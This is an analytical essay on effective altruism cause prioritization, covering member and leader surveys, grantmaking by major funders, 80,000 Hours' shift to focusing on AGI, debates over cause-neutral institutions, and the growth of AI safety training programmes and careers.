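The near tie between health and longtermist causes depends on who filled in the survey. Respondents who called themselves highly engaged in effective altruism gave longtermist causes 38.9 per cent and near-term human causes 29.6 per cent. Less engaged respondents gave longtermist causes 29.7 per cent and near-term human causes 45.8 per cent. The overall averages imply that about 57 per cent of the sample was highly engaged. If only a fifth had been, the averages would have been about 32 per cent for longtermist causes and 43 per cent for near-term human ones.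 Nobody knows the true proportion among effective altruists, because there is no list of them from which to draw a random sample. People who care enough to fill in a long questionnaire are likely to be more engaged than the rest.

### How AI caught up with global health

In 2015 global poverty was clearly the top cause. Ratings of most causes then rose until about 2020, and several have fallen since, including climate change, mental health and nuclear security. Only AI risk and animal welfare have risen fairly steadily since the surveys first included them. By 2024 AI risk was rated as highly as global health.

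Some of this change comes from people who changed their minds. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42 per cent of respondents had switched their main cause since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. This is some evidence that the arguments persuade people who did not start out believing them, but it is weakened because the survey couldn't reach people who had rejected the arguments and left.

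For the same reason, the surveys don't show whether engagement itself makes people favour AI. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same newcomers for several years and keep surveying those who leave. A survey that takes a fresh sample each time can't do this.

Support for work on AI risk also rose without a matching rise in longtermism. In the 2022 survey, 46 per cent agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, and 37 per cent disagreed. Agreement fell slightly by 2024, while the rating for AI risk went up. People who accept longtermism still rate AI risk higher than people who reject longtermism, but the trend suggests that a growing number worry about AI for other reasons, perhaps the risk to people alive now, which Alexander and Nanda stressed. Respondents who rated AI risk highly were also more likely to reject the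 idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts on most topics.

The movement could lose members if it dropped its other causes. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* includes a supplementary survey of about 600 people, run from December 2023 to January 2024. It asked whether respondents would have joined if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57 per cent thought they probably would have, and almost a third thought they probably would not have. Respondents could only guess at what they would have done, and the survey could not include people who stayed away because they saw nothing for them in the movement.

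No later edition of the EA Survey seems to have appeared, and a reader of Ballan's summary asked why there was none in 2025. The latest answers therefore predate 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AI and the rapid progress in AI since then, so opinion may have changed a good deal.

### What leaders want

People who run the movement's organisations wanted about twice as large a share for AI as ordinary members did. In August 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who work on the movement's shared institutions, surveyed its 45 invitees, and 41 replied. The invitees included Berger, MacAskill, Hutchinson and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. On average, respondents thought 65.4 per cent of the movement's work over the next five years should aim to reduce existential risk. The supplementary survey a few months later used similar categories, so the answers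 can be compared.

| Average share of resources | Members | Invited leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from AI | 23.2% | 46.6% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% | about 19% |
| Health, poverty and other help for people in the near term | 29.7% | 13.8% |
| Farmed and wild animals | 23.8% | 12.1% |
| Other | 7.3% | 8.8% |

The last row is the least comparable because, for the leaders, it covers other ways of improving the long-term future. Even so, the leaders on average assigned less than half of all resources to AI and about a quarter to near-term help for people and animals.

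The leaders also disagreed with one another. The standard deviation for existential risk, a measure of how far answers typically fall from the average, was 28.5 points. A leader one standard deviation below the average would give existential risk 37 per cent, and one the same distance above would give it 94 per cent. The organisers said that respondents had answered quickly and warned against taking the results as the view of the movement.

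Leaders may favour AI because they know more about the arguments, or because people who favour AI are more likely to become leaders. The questionnaire offers some support for the second explanation. Respondents rated how much their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy and to the Centre for Effective Altruism, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4 for Open Philanthropy and 2.1 for the Centre. If organisations partly adopt their main funder's priorities, the agreement of 41 leaders is weaker evidence than 41 independent opinions. Rethink Priorities questioned 25 attendees a year later for its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, mostly about skills, hiring and funding needs, so the 2023 figures seem to be the latest of their kind.

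### Whether members overestimate one another's support for AI

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and donated $40 for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the effective altruists found global health and animal welfare more promising than AI risk, though they had expected the community to favour AI risk. They predicted that the community would give AI an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, but their own ratings averaged 3.84. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 45 per cent disagreed.

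A researcher on the EA Survey objected in the comments on *Key takeaways*. In the EA Survey, which was larger, AI and pandemics ranked highest among more than 500 people employed by effective altruist organisations and more than 800 who worked directly on a cause. The researcher also thought "promising" was a poor measure, because people may use the word for a cause that is still small and can call every cause promising. AE Studio answered that its respondents were also highly engaged, each spending more than five hours a week on a cause, but accepted that the EA Survey was a better guide to action because it had a larger sample and asked about resources.

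AE Studio excluded technical alignment researchers from its sample of effective altruists, a fact neither side emphasized. The exclusion must have lowered AI's rating, but it can't explain the whole gap. To raise the average from 3.84 to 4.43, AE Studio would have had to add about 260 alignment researchers who all gave AI the maximum rating, more than doubling the sample. So members probably do overestimate the community's support for AI work, even if the survey's ranking of causes is wrong. AE Studio noticed that members' predictions of the community's views matched the distribution of funding better than members' actual views did, which suggests that people infer what the community thinks from what its largest funder pays for. A member who doubts the case for prioritizing AI may then believe she is nearly alone and say nothing.

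The EA Survey researcher preferred to describe the movement as divided between two groups, while responses to AE Studio's survey clustered around the middle and leaned slightly negative. On either description, at least a large minority think the movement has moved too far towards AI.

### The missing figures for rationalists

LessWrong's community surveys have asked about charitable donations and global catastrophic risks, including AI, but none seems to have asked users to divide resources among causes as the EA Survey does. The priorities of rationalists and effective altruists therefore can't be compared directly. The EA Survey's results can't be used to represent rationalists, because about 78 per cent of the LessWrong users surveyed in 2016 did not call themselves effective altruists. The claim that many rationalists put AI above everything else rests instead on essays, institutions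 and grants, and the share who do so is unknown.

The alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey are an imperfect substitute for rationalists. Many work at universities or AI companies and may have no connection with rationalism beyond reading LessWrong. AE Studio asked them to rate approaches to alignment, not causes, so their answers don't show how they would compare AI with malaria. About two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, though they thought their colleagues did. They put less weight on compassion and more on liberty than the effective altruists did. AE Studio took this to mean that effective altruists may be more receptive to plainly humanitarian work. This difference might be one source of the dispute over causes, but psychological averages from 375 volunteers are weak evidence for that.

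The most recent estimates of the probability of catastrophe come from the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on such risks. In February 2026, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median estimate of 25 per cent, and a mean of 34 per cent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The median attendee gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do more than 90 per cent of 2025's jobs by 2033.

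A critic complained that the organisers mostly invite people who already share their outlook. Another listed groups with other views, including the circle around MIRI, and an attendee thought that only about half of those groups were decently represented. The median therefore probably understates how worried the most pessimistic rationalists are. It is also far higher than the estimates people outside AI safety tend to give. A commenter cited a forecasting tournament in which subject experts and highly accurate forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. Their estimates ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th. A survey could therefore produce a high or a low number depending on who was asked.

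The 59 attendees were asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into each danger, and 43 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. The attendees leaned very slightly towards less for preventing AI systems from taking over by themselves, the danger that worries Yudkowsky most, mainly because of those who expected advanced AI after 2032. The question was ambiguous, since some may have wanted more for everything while others assumed a fixed total.

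### Where the money goes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund concentrates on AI risk and recommends grants for Jaan Tallinn to make. Twelve people judged the applications for its 2025 round, including Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of MIRI and the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The judges estimated how much good each additional sum would do for an applicant, and Tallinn decided how much to rely on each judge. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommended grants totaling $34.33 million.

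Most of the listed grants are for AI. The largest, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. MIRI was recommended for $1.6 million, nearly all of it on the advice of a panel that did not include Soares or Bourgon. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, was recommended for $1.3 million. Three groups that work on biological threats share about $2.3 million, or 7 per cent of the total. No listed grant pays for malaria prevention or for campaigns on behalf of farmed animals, though $83,000 is for a group that tries to make AI models care more about animals. Another $166,000 is for the team at Rethink Priorities that compares causes, so the fund also supports some research that could test its own priorities.

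These grants are evidence about Tallinn and his advisers, and about who applied. A malaria charity would have little reason to apply to a fund known for AI safety. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10–20 million for the largest part of the round, with recommendations due in September. The 2025 estimate was similar but covered all parts of that round, and the final total was well above it.

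Coefficient Giving spends far more, both overall and on AI. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50 per cent from the previous year. Grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million. The $157 million is more than four times Tallinn's entire round, and it excludes Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy. A much larger funder can thus spend more on AI than one that concentrates on it, even while spreading its money over many causes.

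Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants to help people and farm animals. If it counts money the same way as the letter, roughly $600 million went to everything else, including AI and pandemics. This split is approximate because both the $400 million figure and the letter's total are minimums.

In 2026 the balance may tip towards health. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's programmes, announced in July, is about as much as it directed in total in 2025. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) forecasts total grants of about $1 billion or somewhat more in 2026 from all donors together, so some of the commitment will probably be spent after that year. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025 and had already passed $400 million by the middle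 of 2026.

GiveWell can grow this fast partly because it lowered its standard. It used to fund programmes it estimated to be at least eight times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and now accepts six times, which may add about $90 million in grants this year. Its research staff has also grown from 38 to 79 in two years. AI safety funding is harder to expand. Berger warned that Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not rise dramatically in 2026, because its staff have limited time and may do more good by helping to start organisations that can use large sums in 2027 and 2028. Health may therefore take a larger share of grants this year even if nobody at Coefficient Giving has become less worried about AI, since grants depend on what a funder can usefully spend as well as on what it thinks is important.

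Berger has become more worried about AI. He spent most of his career there on global health and wellbeing, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now writes that people with short timelines have predicted AI progress much more accurately than he did, and that he sees fast progress as the default. A change of view by someone who had run the health side is better evidence than agreement from a person hired to work on AI. But a judgement about how fast AI will develop doesn't settle how much good AI grants do, and he still favours a broad portfolio.

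Most of Coefficient Giving's money also comes from one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz. Other donors supplied a little over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total. Its grants therefore reflect the beliefs of the couple and their advisers much more than those of the 1,850 people who answered the EA Survey.

That may change as AI companies make more people rich. Berger expects the AI boom to bring a surge of new philanthropy, and GiveWell is hiring partly because it expects substantial new money in the coming years. Neither says which causes these donors will choose. If they mostly choose AI safety, a funder that cares about the overall balance should move its own money towards health and animals. Its grants would then make it look less concerned about AI than it is.

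## Whether shared institutions should stay neutral between causes

Effective altruists who disagree about whether to prioritize animal welfare, global health or AI go to the same conferences, post on the same forum and have often sought advice from the same careers service, 80,000 Hours. The people who run these shared institutions can't avoid the dispute, because they decide who gets a conference place, which articles go on the front page and which causes newcomers hear about first. Most of these institutions used to try to serve every cause. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its new work on AI, which reopened an argument about what the others should do.

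### Why equal treatment is hard to keep up

West (2024), in *Cause-Generality Is Hard If Some Causes Have Higher ROI* (return on investment), explained why it is difficult to serve every cause equally. He assumed that all causes are equally valuable, so his argument doesn't depend on AI mattering most. Causes would still differ in how much they gain from one more worker, because they differ in the money and staff they already have and the skills they need. For example, West thought a university group for effective altruism was more useful to AI safety than to global health.

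The organisers of such a group can spend heavily on everyone, with paid staff and individual career coaching, but this wastes money on causes that gain little from it. They can run the group cheaply with volunteers, but this neglects the causes that would gain most from more spending. To avoid both problems, they have to treat members differently according to cause. West thought the movement had mostly spent heavily on everyone, with AI safety funding paying for general work that people in other causes used for free, and he wasn't sure funders would let this continue.

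Treating causes unequally also has drawbacks. A conference might admit the top 30 per cent of applicants from AI safety but only the top 5 per cent of animal advocates. West expected that some applicants would then lie about their interests, and that animal advocates would resent getting less than equally dedicated people in AI. He also saw a benefit, because people would learn early which careers the organisers valued and could plan accordingly.

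West guessed that $100 spent on a general effective altruism group recruits 30 to 90 per cent as many workers for a given cause as $100 spent on a group for that cause alone. But a general group recruits for several causes at once, so it can do more good with the same money. Suppose there are three causes, and a general group recruits half as many people for each as a specialised group would. If all recruits are equally valuable, the general group does 1.5 times as much good as a specialised one. But if a recruit to AI safety is worth ten recruits to either of the other causes, the general group does only 0.6 times as much good as an AI safety group.

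| Value of a recruit to AI safety, compared with a recruit to either other cause | Recruiting rate at which a general group matches an AI group |
|---|---|
| Equal | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 5 times | 71% |
| 10 times | 83% |
| 100 times | 98% |

Funders who are undecided between causes should therefore favour general groups. But a funder who becomes convinced that AI matters 100 times as much as other causes has a reason to stop funding general groups, even on West's most favourable guess.

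West's commenters thought even a funder who cared only about AI should pay for some general work. The first few general events reach people who respond to the movement's broader ideas and would never attend a meeting about AI. One commenter compared this to a company that recruits at a leading university's general careers fair rather than at a specialist university, because the leading university's students may have more potential. A group that joins a single cause also gets drawn into that cause's disputes. Another commenter described a group in their country that promoted cultivated meat and was criticised by other animal activists for not being a vegan group.

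### General, impartial or even-handed

West said cause-generality was at risk, but a commenter thought this was the wrong word and suggested that the organisers had lost their agnosticism instead. In Schubert's terms, a resource is general if it can serve any cause. A conference that admits AI researchers more easily than hen campaigners can still be general, because what people gain from attending isn't specific to one cause.

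West answered with the example of a talk to meat scientists. The speaker thinks plant-based and cultivated proteins are equally likely to be twice as good a cause as bed nets or half as good. The scientists would be ten times as useful working on proteins as on bed nets. On those assumptions, persuading them to work on proteins does 12.5 times as much expected good as persuading them to work on bed nets. The speaker therefore has good reason to talk about proteins without a settled view of which cause is better.

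The commenter accepted that the two of them had found a separate idea that needed its own name. "Even-handedness", a word the commenter had used, fits it well. An institution can compare causes impartially and offer services that help with any of them, yet still give some causes much more than others. Critics of 80,000 Hours wanted more than impartiality from it, and many were asking for general services or even-handed treatment.

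### What 80,000 Hours decided

80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016 but kept publishing articles and podcasts about many other problems. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives its reasons for the shift. The staff thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive soon, and that people had limited time to influence it before governments and companies settled the laws and norms. They also thought that few people were working on the risks and that 80,000 Hours was in a position to bring in more.

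Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, wrote in the comments that staff mostly use "AGI" for a system that does as well as at least half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. David Mathers, a reader, objected that the announcement cited a public forecast with a much weaker definition, which a model could meet largely by passing some benchmarks and assembling a model car. Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a mediocre stand-in and said he had included it to show how far expectations had moved. The objection weakens one piece of evidence for an early date, but the rest of the case doesn't depend on that forecast.

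80,000 Hours called its decision to focus on AI cause-impartial, because it still aimed to do the most good for others over the long term and had concluded that AI was probably the best way to do so. A reader called Larks agreed, pointing out that 80,000 Hours had never covered opera or beach cleaning either. The decision was impartial, since staff who think the best careers are in AI would be hiding their conclusion if they gave ten causes equal space. But that doesn't settle whether a general service was more useful to the world than a specialised one.

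The organisation kept more than its critics feared. Bowerman published the plans for each programme two weeks after the announcement.

| Programme | Plan from April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Podcast | About 80% of episodes on AI, up from about 40% over the previous two years |
| Website | Old articles stay online, new ones have to bear on AI, and newcomers still start with the general career guide |
| Advising | Little change, with a higher bar for people not mainly interested in AI |
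| Job board | Less staff time, and probably fewer listings, for health, climate and animal jobs |
| Headhunting | Still focused on AI, as before |

80,000 Hours staff would judge each project by how much it helped AI go better rather than how closely it related to AI, so work on pandemics and nuclear weapons could still qualify. The organization also stopped investigating careers in unrelated causes and cut back its work on building the effective altruism community. It acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected and invited others to work on them.

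### What the critics wanted to keep

When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on the EA Forum, a reader called Rockwell made the most popular objection. She was fairly convinced that the new direction was valuable but wished 80,000 Hours had launched it under another name. The old service had thirteen years of refinement, public trust and high search rankings, which smaller groups couldn't quickly replace. She also argued that if AI were five years away, the world would need experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work now, whatever they thought of AI.

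Another critic, who worked on AI full-time, agreed that it was probably the top cause but thought central organisations should not commit to one cause when so much was uncertain. The critic also cited the survey answers about joining a movement that neglected one's favourite cause. Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, accepted that the organisation might lose some of its audience. She hoped to reach new people, such as older professionals who respond to urgency, and thought a smaller audience could still do more good because careers differ so much in impact.

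Romain Barbe's history shows how a general career service can help the AI cause. He found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good in his career, and was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI or existential risk. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority, gave the largest share of a year's donations to AI, managed the French translation of the career guide and co-founded a French fundraising group. He is only one person, and nobody can count the people who would have come in through an AI site instead. West's estimate of 30 to 90 per cent is an attempt to measure cases like his.

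Koehler and her colleague Cody Fenwick said they had considered a second website and might still build one. But they had limited staff, a new site would need time to attract readers, and they thought their existing site failed to tell people how urgent AI was. Caleb Parikh, who supported the change, thought it was better than having the senior staff leave to start an AI project while others ran a weaker version of the old service under the same name.

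The critics' case, as Jakob Lohmar put it, was that effective altruism should have a careers service covering every cause, and that 80,000 Hours should continue to run it because it was the best organisation to do so. A reader called Jason pointed out that the same argument works for AI, since the movement also needs an excellent AI careers service and only 80,000 Hours could provide one quickly. The choice then depends on which service somebody else could replace more easily, and how long the movement could manage without it. A new AI service might take too long to become known if AGI is five years away, but if it is twenty years away, 80,000 Hours could have built one slowly and left the general service alone. The disagreement about the brand was therefore partly about when AGI would arrive.

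Noah Birnbaum's university group in Chicago used to end its introductory course by encouraging students to apply for advice from 80,000 Hours. The group had already become uneasy about how much of that advice concerned AI, and Birnbaum expected to stop referring students. Neel Nanda thought open advocacy was much better than an appearance of neutrality. Jason replied that advisers can hold strong opinions and still help clients pursue other goals, as most therapists do, though he accepted that 80,000 Hours had never worked quite like that. Nanda's point is a reason for advisers not to pretend they have no view, but it doesn't show that they must recruit for the view they hold.

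Critics also asked what would make 80,000 Hours return to a broader focus. One suggested that it publicly commit to doing so if investment in AI fell below a specified amount or models missed a specified benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said only that it would look for signs that its plan was failing. Koehler wrote that if AI progressed slowly, the organisation's reputation and impact would probably suffer, but the world would be better off.

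### What has happened since

80,000 Hours originally wrote that AGI by 2030 was plausible, and in early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade". It still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely. It gives neither period more than half of the probability.

The strategy stayed the same. This may be consistent with responding to evidence, since a ten-year timeline is still short and 80,000 Hours' argument never required AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours (2026) again calls itself cause-neutral and says its activities would change if AI stopped being the most pressing problem, but it gives no threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether another five-year delay would change anything. It also describes AI problems as the most pressing "by a considerable margin" and expects AI that can do most economically valuable mental work to exist by 2040,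 a date it chose as a conservative estimate.

80,000 Hours reported in its review to mid-2025 that people had already spent more than twice as many hours with its material that year as in all of 2024, mostly because of its videos. According to its *Half-year update*, it reached 50 staff, and a video about the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" passed three million views. Website visits fell, which it attributed mainly to spending less on marketing its newsletter. Its general career guide was due from Penguin Random House in late May 2026, with two new chapters on AI.

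These results show that focusing on AI did not leave 80,000 Hours without an audience, as some had feared it would. They don't show how many viewers changed careers, or how many people never discovered work on animals or global health because the old service was gone. Critics cared most about the second number, and estimating it would require surveying newcomers to other causes.

Probably Good, a careers service that covers many causes, announced around the time of 80,000 Hours' change that it was restarting its advising, and Animal Advocacy Careers already served people interested in animals. Jason therefore thought that 80,000 Hours was free to specialise. He thought the EA Forum or a university group had a stronger duty to share its space, because each is close to a natural monopoly. Whether an institution is close to a natural monopoly is a better test than whether it calls itself neutral.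 Two competing forums would each be less useful, since people post where others read, but a student can easily consult two careers services.

### Splitting the movement by cause

Some people have wanted to go further and replace general institutions with specialised ones. In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy set up a working group to consider whether the movement should spend less on recruiting people to effective altruism and more on recruiting them directly to its causes. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, had collapsed a few months earlier, and AI was advancing quickly. The group included staff from Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, along with Bowerman and William MacAskill.

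They met only twice, then answered an anonymous questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 10. One question asked how far to rebalance, with 5 meaning no change and 10 meaning recruitment only through causes. One person chose 3 and the rest chose between 6 and 8. They agreed that the Centre should replace one of its three annual conferences with one about AI or existential risk, mainly to see how well it worked, and keep running general conferences.

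They disagreed about a complete split. Three of the eight wanted the Centre to run only cause-specific conferences, and five didn't. The vote was the same on dropping "EA" from the Forum's name. Five thought 80,000 Hours should be more open about its focus on existential risk, and two disagreed. Six thought it was a problem that a significant part of the movement's recruitment understated its concern with existential risk. Bowerman became chief executive the following January, so the 2025 announcement followed a direction several leaders had wanted for two years.

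The strongest argument for splitting is honesty. A student who joins to fight malaria and finds that the organisers mainly hope she'll work on AI has a fair complaint, which she wouldn't have against an AI group. But a reader from the New York group, which works with people in many causes, worried that funders would dismantle organisations that had taken years to build instead of asking them to run the new projects. She also thought the working group lacked people who meet newcomers in person. The working group had no power to make decisions, but Open Philanthropy's team for longtermist community growth was already planning to spend a larger share on longtermist causes.

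A complete split would also remove the places where people compare causes. Everyone at an AI conference has already chosen AI, so they have little reason to ask whether the welfare of hens matters more. Specialised groups could invite critics, but the Center for Applied Rationality's experience suggests that this gets harder once a group's donors and staff share one aim.

### Keeping principles first

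The Centre for Effective Altruism chose the opposite course. In 2024 its chief executive, Zach Robinson, adopted what he calls a "principles-first" approach. The Centre teaches people to ask how they can do the most good and gives them tools to answer the question, without recommending one fixed answer. When 80,000 Hours changed direction, Robinson's chief of staff, Oscar Howie, wrote that the Centre's approach was unchanged. He said the Centre exists to serve the world, not the movement, but that it believes it can do the most good by steadily increasing the number of people who apply effective altruist principles.

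The policy suits an institution whose members are as divided as the surveys suggest. It also keeps a place for people who might find a flaw in the case for AI, a place Reardon feared the movement was losing. But it doesn't solve West's problem, because the Centre still has to decide how many AI talks to schedule, and an organiser who puts principles first could defend almost any number.

The policy also has practical limits. Although the Centre was the institution most committed to neutrality, it left a smaller group to replace the neutral careers service the movement had lost. In the same thread, Robinson said he wanted there to be careers resources that served every cause, but he didn't think the Centre should host them for now. It had no significant staff for career advice, and building the service would take a lot of work. He suggested Probably Good as the natural home.

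### MacAskill's third way

In October 2025 MacAskill argued that a principles-first approach could become an excuse for keeping the same causes. He accepted the principle, but thought it should have changed people's priorities more, given how much AI had changed the world. He compared the movement to Y Combinator, which will invest in start-ups in any industry. He said about 90 per cent of its recent companies worked on AI, because it expected to make the most money there, though the only published source he could find said over 50 per cent.

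MacAskill saw two common attitudes to the movement's future. Some people, many of them in AI safety, thought effective altruism had done its job by noticing AI early and could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed a third course, in which the movement would continue its work on health, animals, AI safety and pandemics, and would also work to make the transition to a world with AGI go well. Beyond AI safety, that would include the welfare of AI systems, the character that companies give them, AI that manipulates opinion, the use of AI by a small group to seize power, and the governance of outer space.

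He suggested rough shares. Perhaps 30 per cent or more of introductory teaching would cover causes outside the usual four, and about half of public debate online would concern the transition to AGI. About 15 per cent of people would work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30 per cent or more, and at least half would consider moving into them within a few years.

He argued mainly that the newer problems were together at least as important as technical AI safety and pandemics but had far fewer people working on them. AI safety had training fellowships and some employers offering around $1 million a year, including shares, while there was almost no route into work on the newer causes. These causes also needed people who would follow an unfamiliar argument and change plans quickly, which he considered a strength of effective altruists. He found the movement intellectually adrift and its Forum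 disappointing, and he hoped that difficult new questions would revive the movement. He also thought people with an effective altruist outlook did unusually valuable work even within AI safety.

He also wanted the movement to put less emphasis on growth and more on its culture, and used a formula from economics to explain why:

*V* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α)

Here *V* is the good that the movement does, *K* is its money, *L* is its people's work, α sets how much money counts relative to work, and *A* is its culture, institutions and knowledge. If money and work both double, so does *V*, and a 10 per cent improvement in *A* then adds twice as much good as before. MacAskill expected billions of dollars in new donations from people enriched by AI, so he thought *A* deserved more attention. He added that returns probably diminish as the movement grows, which makes the effect smaller. The formula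 explains why good judgement matters more in a richer movement, but it is not evidence that he chose the right causes.

One reader replied that MacAskill should measure the movement by its results as well as its ideas. GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, and campaigners had made progress against factory farming. The reader warned that people who had spent years learning a field shouldn't abandon it too quickly for the next idea. MacAskill answered that effective altruists ask whether they are doing the most good, so doing a lot of good isn't enough. If a few causes are far better than the rest, choosing badly wastes much of the movement's potential, and he thought that most social movements become stuck on old priorities. Both positions allow someone with twenty years in malaria control to stay there while newcomers explore, but they conflict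 over what to teach the newcomers.

MacAskill's proposal has less to offer people who think an AI takeover is very likely. He admitted his arguments from neglect and intellectual renewal might seem very weak to them, because nobody will need rules for outer space if a hostile AI is in control. But he had found people who thought the risk was much higher than he did and still agreed with him to varying degrees. The answers from the Summit on Existential Security give him some support, since most attendees wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power.

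A harder problem is that few organisations yet employ people in these fields. MacAskill compared them to AI safety as it was in about 2014 and expected most people to keep other jobs until the fields were ready. His 15 per cent therefore depends on founders and funders as much as on what people discuss on the Forum.

He thought university groups had a particular reason to teach the newer causes. A 20-year-old member would typically need about three years before contributing to AI safety, so could start in 2028 at the earliest, which might be too late if AI arrives early. Many of the other problems would still matter after that. The best counter-argument he had heard was that interest in AI safety was booming, and a campus with only a general group would miss the chance to recruit from it. His tentative answer was that universities should have both kinds of group where possible, with many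 joint events. A commenter had suggested something similar to West. This arrangement would let AI funders pay for AI groups without closing the general ones, though the general groups would still need funding from someone.

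## Where AI safety careers fall between the two views

The 20-year-old in MacAskill's example can't divide her career among causes the way a foundation divides its money. She will probably hold one full-time job at a time and need years to become good at it. People who put AI first and people who favour breadth would both advise many newcomers to try AI safety. They disagree mainly about what to advise people who would be much better at something else.

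### Two ways in

Some people choose AI safety after comparing causes. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd recalled that the organisation was telling people around 2015 or 2016 that it was a good time to work on AI. He kept building the effective altruism movement instead, because that work suited his skills better, he was unsure about AI, and a community that wants to do good in general can change causes later. He thought the case for direct work grew stronger as the forecast dates for advanced AI moved closer, and he has spent the last few years on AI. He said he "almost" wishes he had followed the early advice.

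Other people go into AI safety without first comparing it with causes such as malaria. A computer science student may find it fascinating that nobody can reliably tell what a model's goals are, and a civil servant may start to worry after a new model frightens her colleagues. They may work alongside someone who compared ten causes before choosing AI, and all three may do equally good work. Their choices might differ if the danger from AI turned out to be small. The person who compared causes would have a reason to move to the next one on her list, while the student might stay because he enjoys the research.

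### Who is entering the field

No training programme seems to publish figures on which route its students took. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, does try to find out whether applicants want to do the work for the right reasons. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) explains that applicants rank the risks from AI and are scored on how closely their order matches a reference order. In the summer 2026 round, mentors shortlisted 15 per cent of the highest-scoring fifth and 4 per cent of the lowest-scoring fifth. Most of that gap arose in screening before mentors saw the applications. The number of kinds of safety programme an applicant had taken part in predicted almost nothing.

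Applicants can pass this test without comparing AI with any other cause. MATS tells them it wants people committed to making AI safe, "not just a general career in AI", and a charity has good reason to screen out careerists. But applicants also lose points for an unusual and perhaps correct view of which AI risks matter most, so agreement among graduates is weak evidence that the reference order is right.

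MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 2,210 completed applications for the summer 2026 round, which had about 120 places, up from 1,184 four rounds earlier. Over the four rounds before that one, the share of applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 to 28 per cent, while the share at bachelor's level fell from 44 to 35 per cent. Most of the former fellows who answered a 2025 survey worked at AI safety organisations (MATS, 2026), but successful fellows were probably more likely to reply.

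BlueDot Impact takes people at an earlier stage. It says its introductory course takes 25 hours and is open to people of any background. According to its *About us* page, it began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and has trained more than 10,000 people.

The best evidence on what such courses change comes from an early one. *2022 AI alignment course* reports that 5 per cent of its 342 participants worked on AI safety at the start and 37 per cent did later. Of the 105 people who moved into the field, the course was probably decisive for only 20. The other 85 were already interested, perhaps through friends, the news or a general effective altruism group, and the course sped up their move. At £440 per student, the course cost about £7,500 for each career it probably redirected, which is cheap if those people do useful work.

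*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. These are guesses based on organisations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. A commenter noticed that each revision had also raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the latest count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low.

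Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. The analysis put yearly growth at 21 per cent for technical work and about 30 per cent for the rest. At those rates, the total would now be almost 1,400. In a March newspaper column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Her estimate seems to cover mainly the AI companies.

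More people applied to one round of one fellowship than were counted in the whole field in 2025. The field is tiny for the size of the problem, but that doesn't mean it badly needs one more junior researcher. Todd said that when 80,000 Hours asked organisations what staff they lacked, many named people who can manage, hire and keep accounts.

### How well a person fits a job

80,000 Hours has long used a simple rule to combine the choice of cause with a person's abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* gives it as:

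total impact = average impact of the option × personal fit

Personal fit is how productive someone would be in a job compared with the other people likely to take it. A person who would do twice as much as a typical colleague has a fit of 2. *How to find the right career for you*, from 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, still multiplies a job's impact by personal fit, and advises against taking a high-impact job that you would be bad at.

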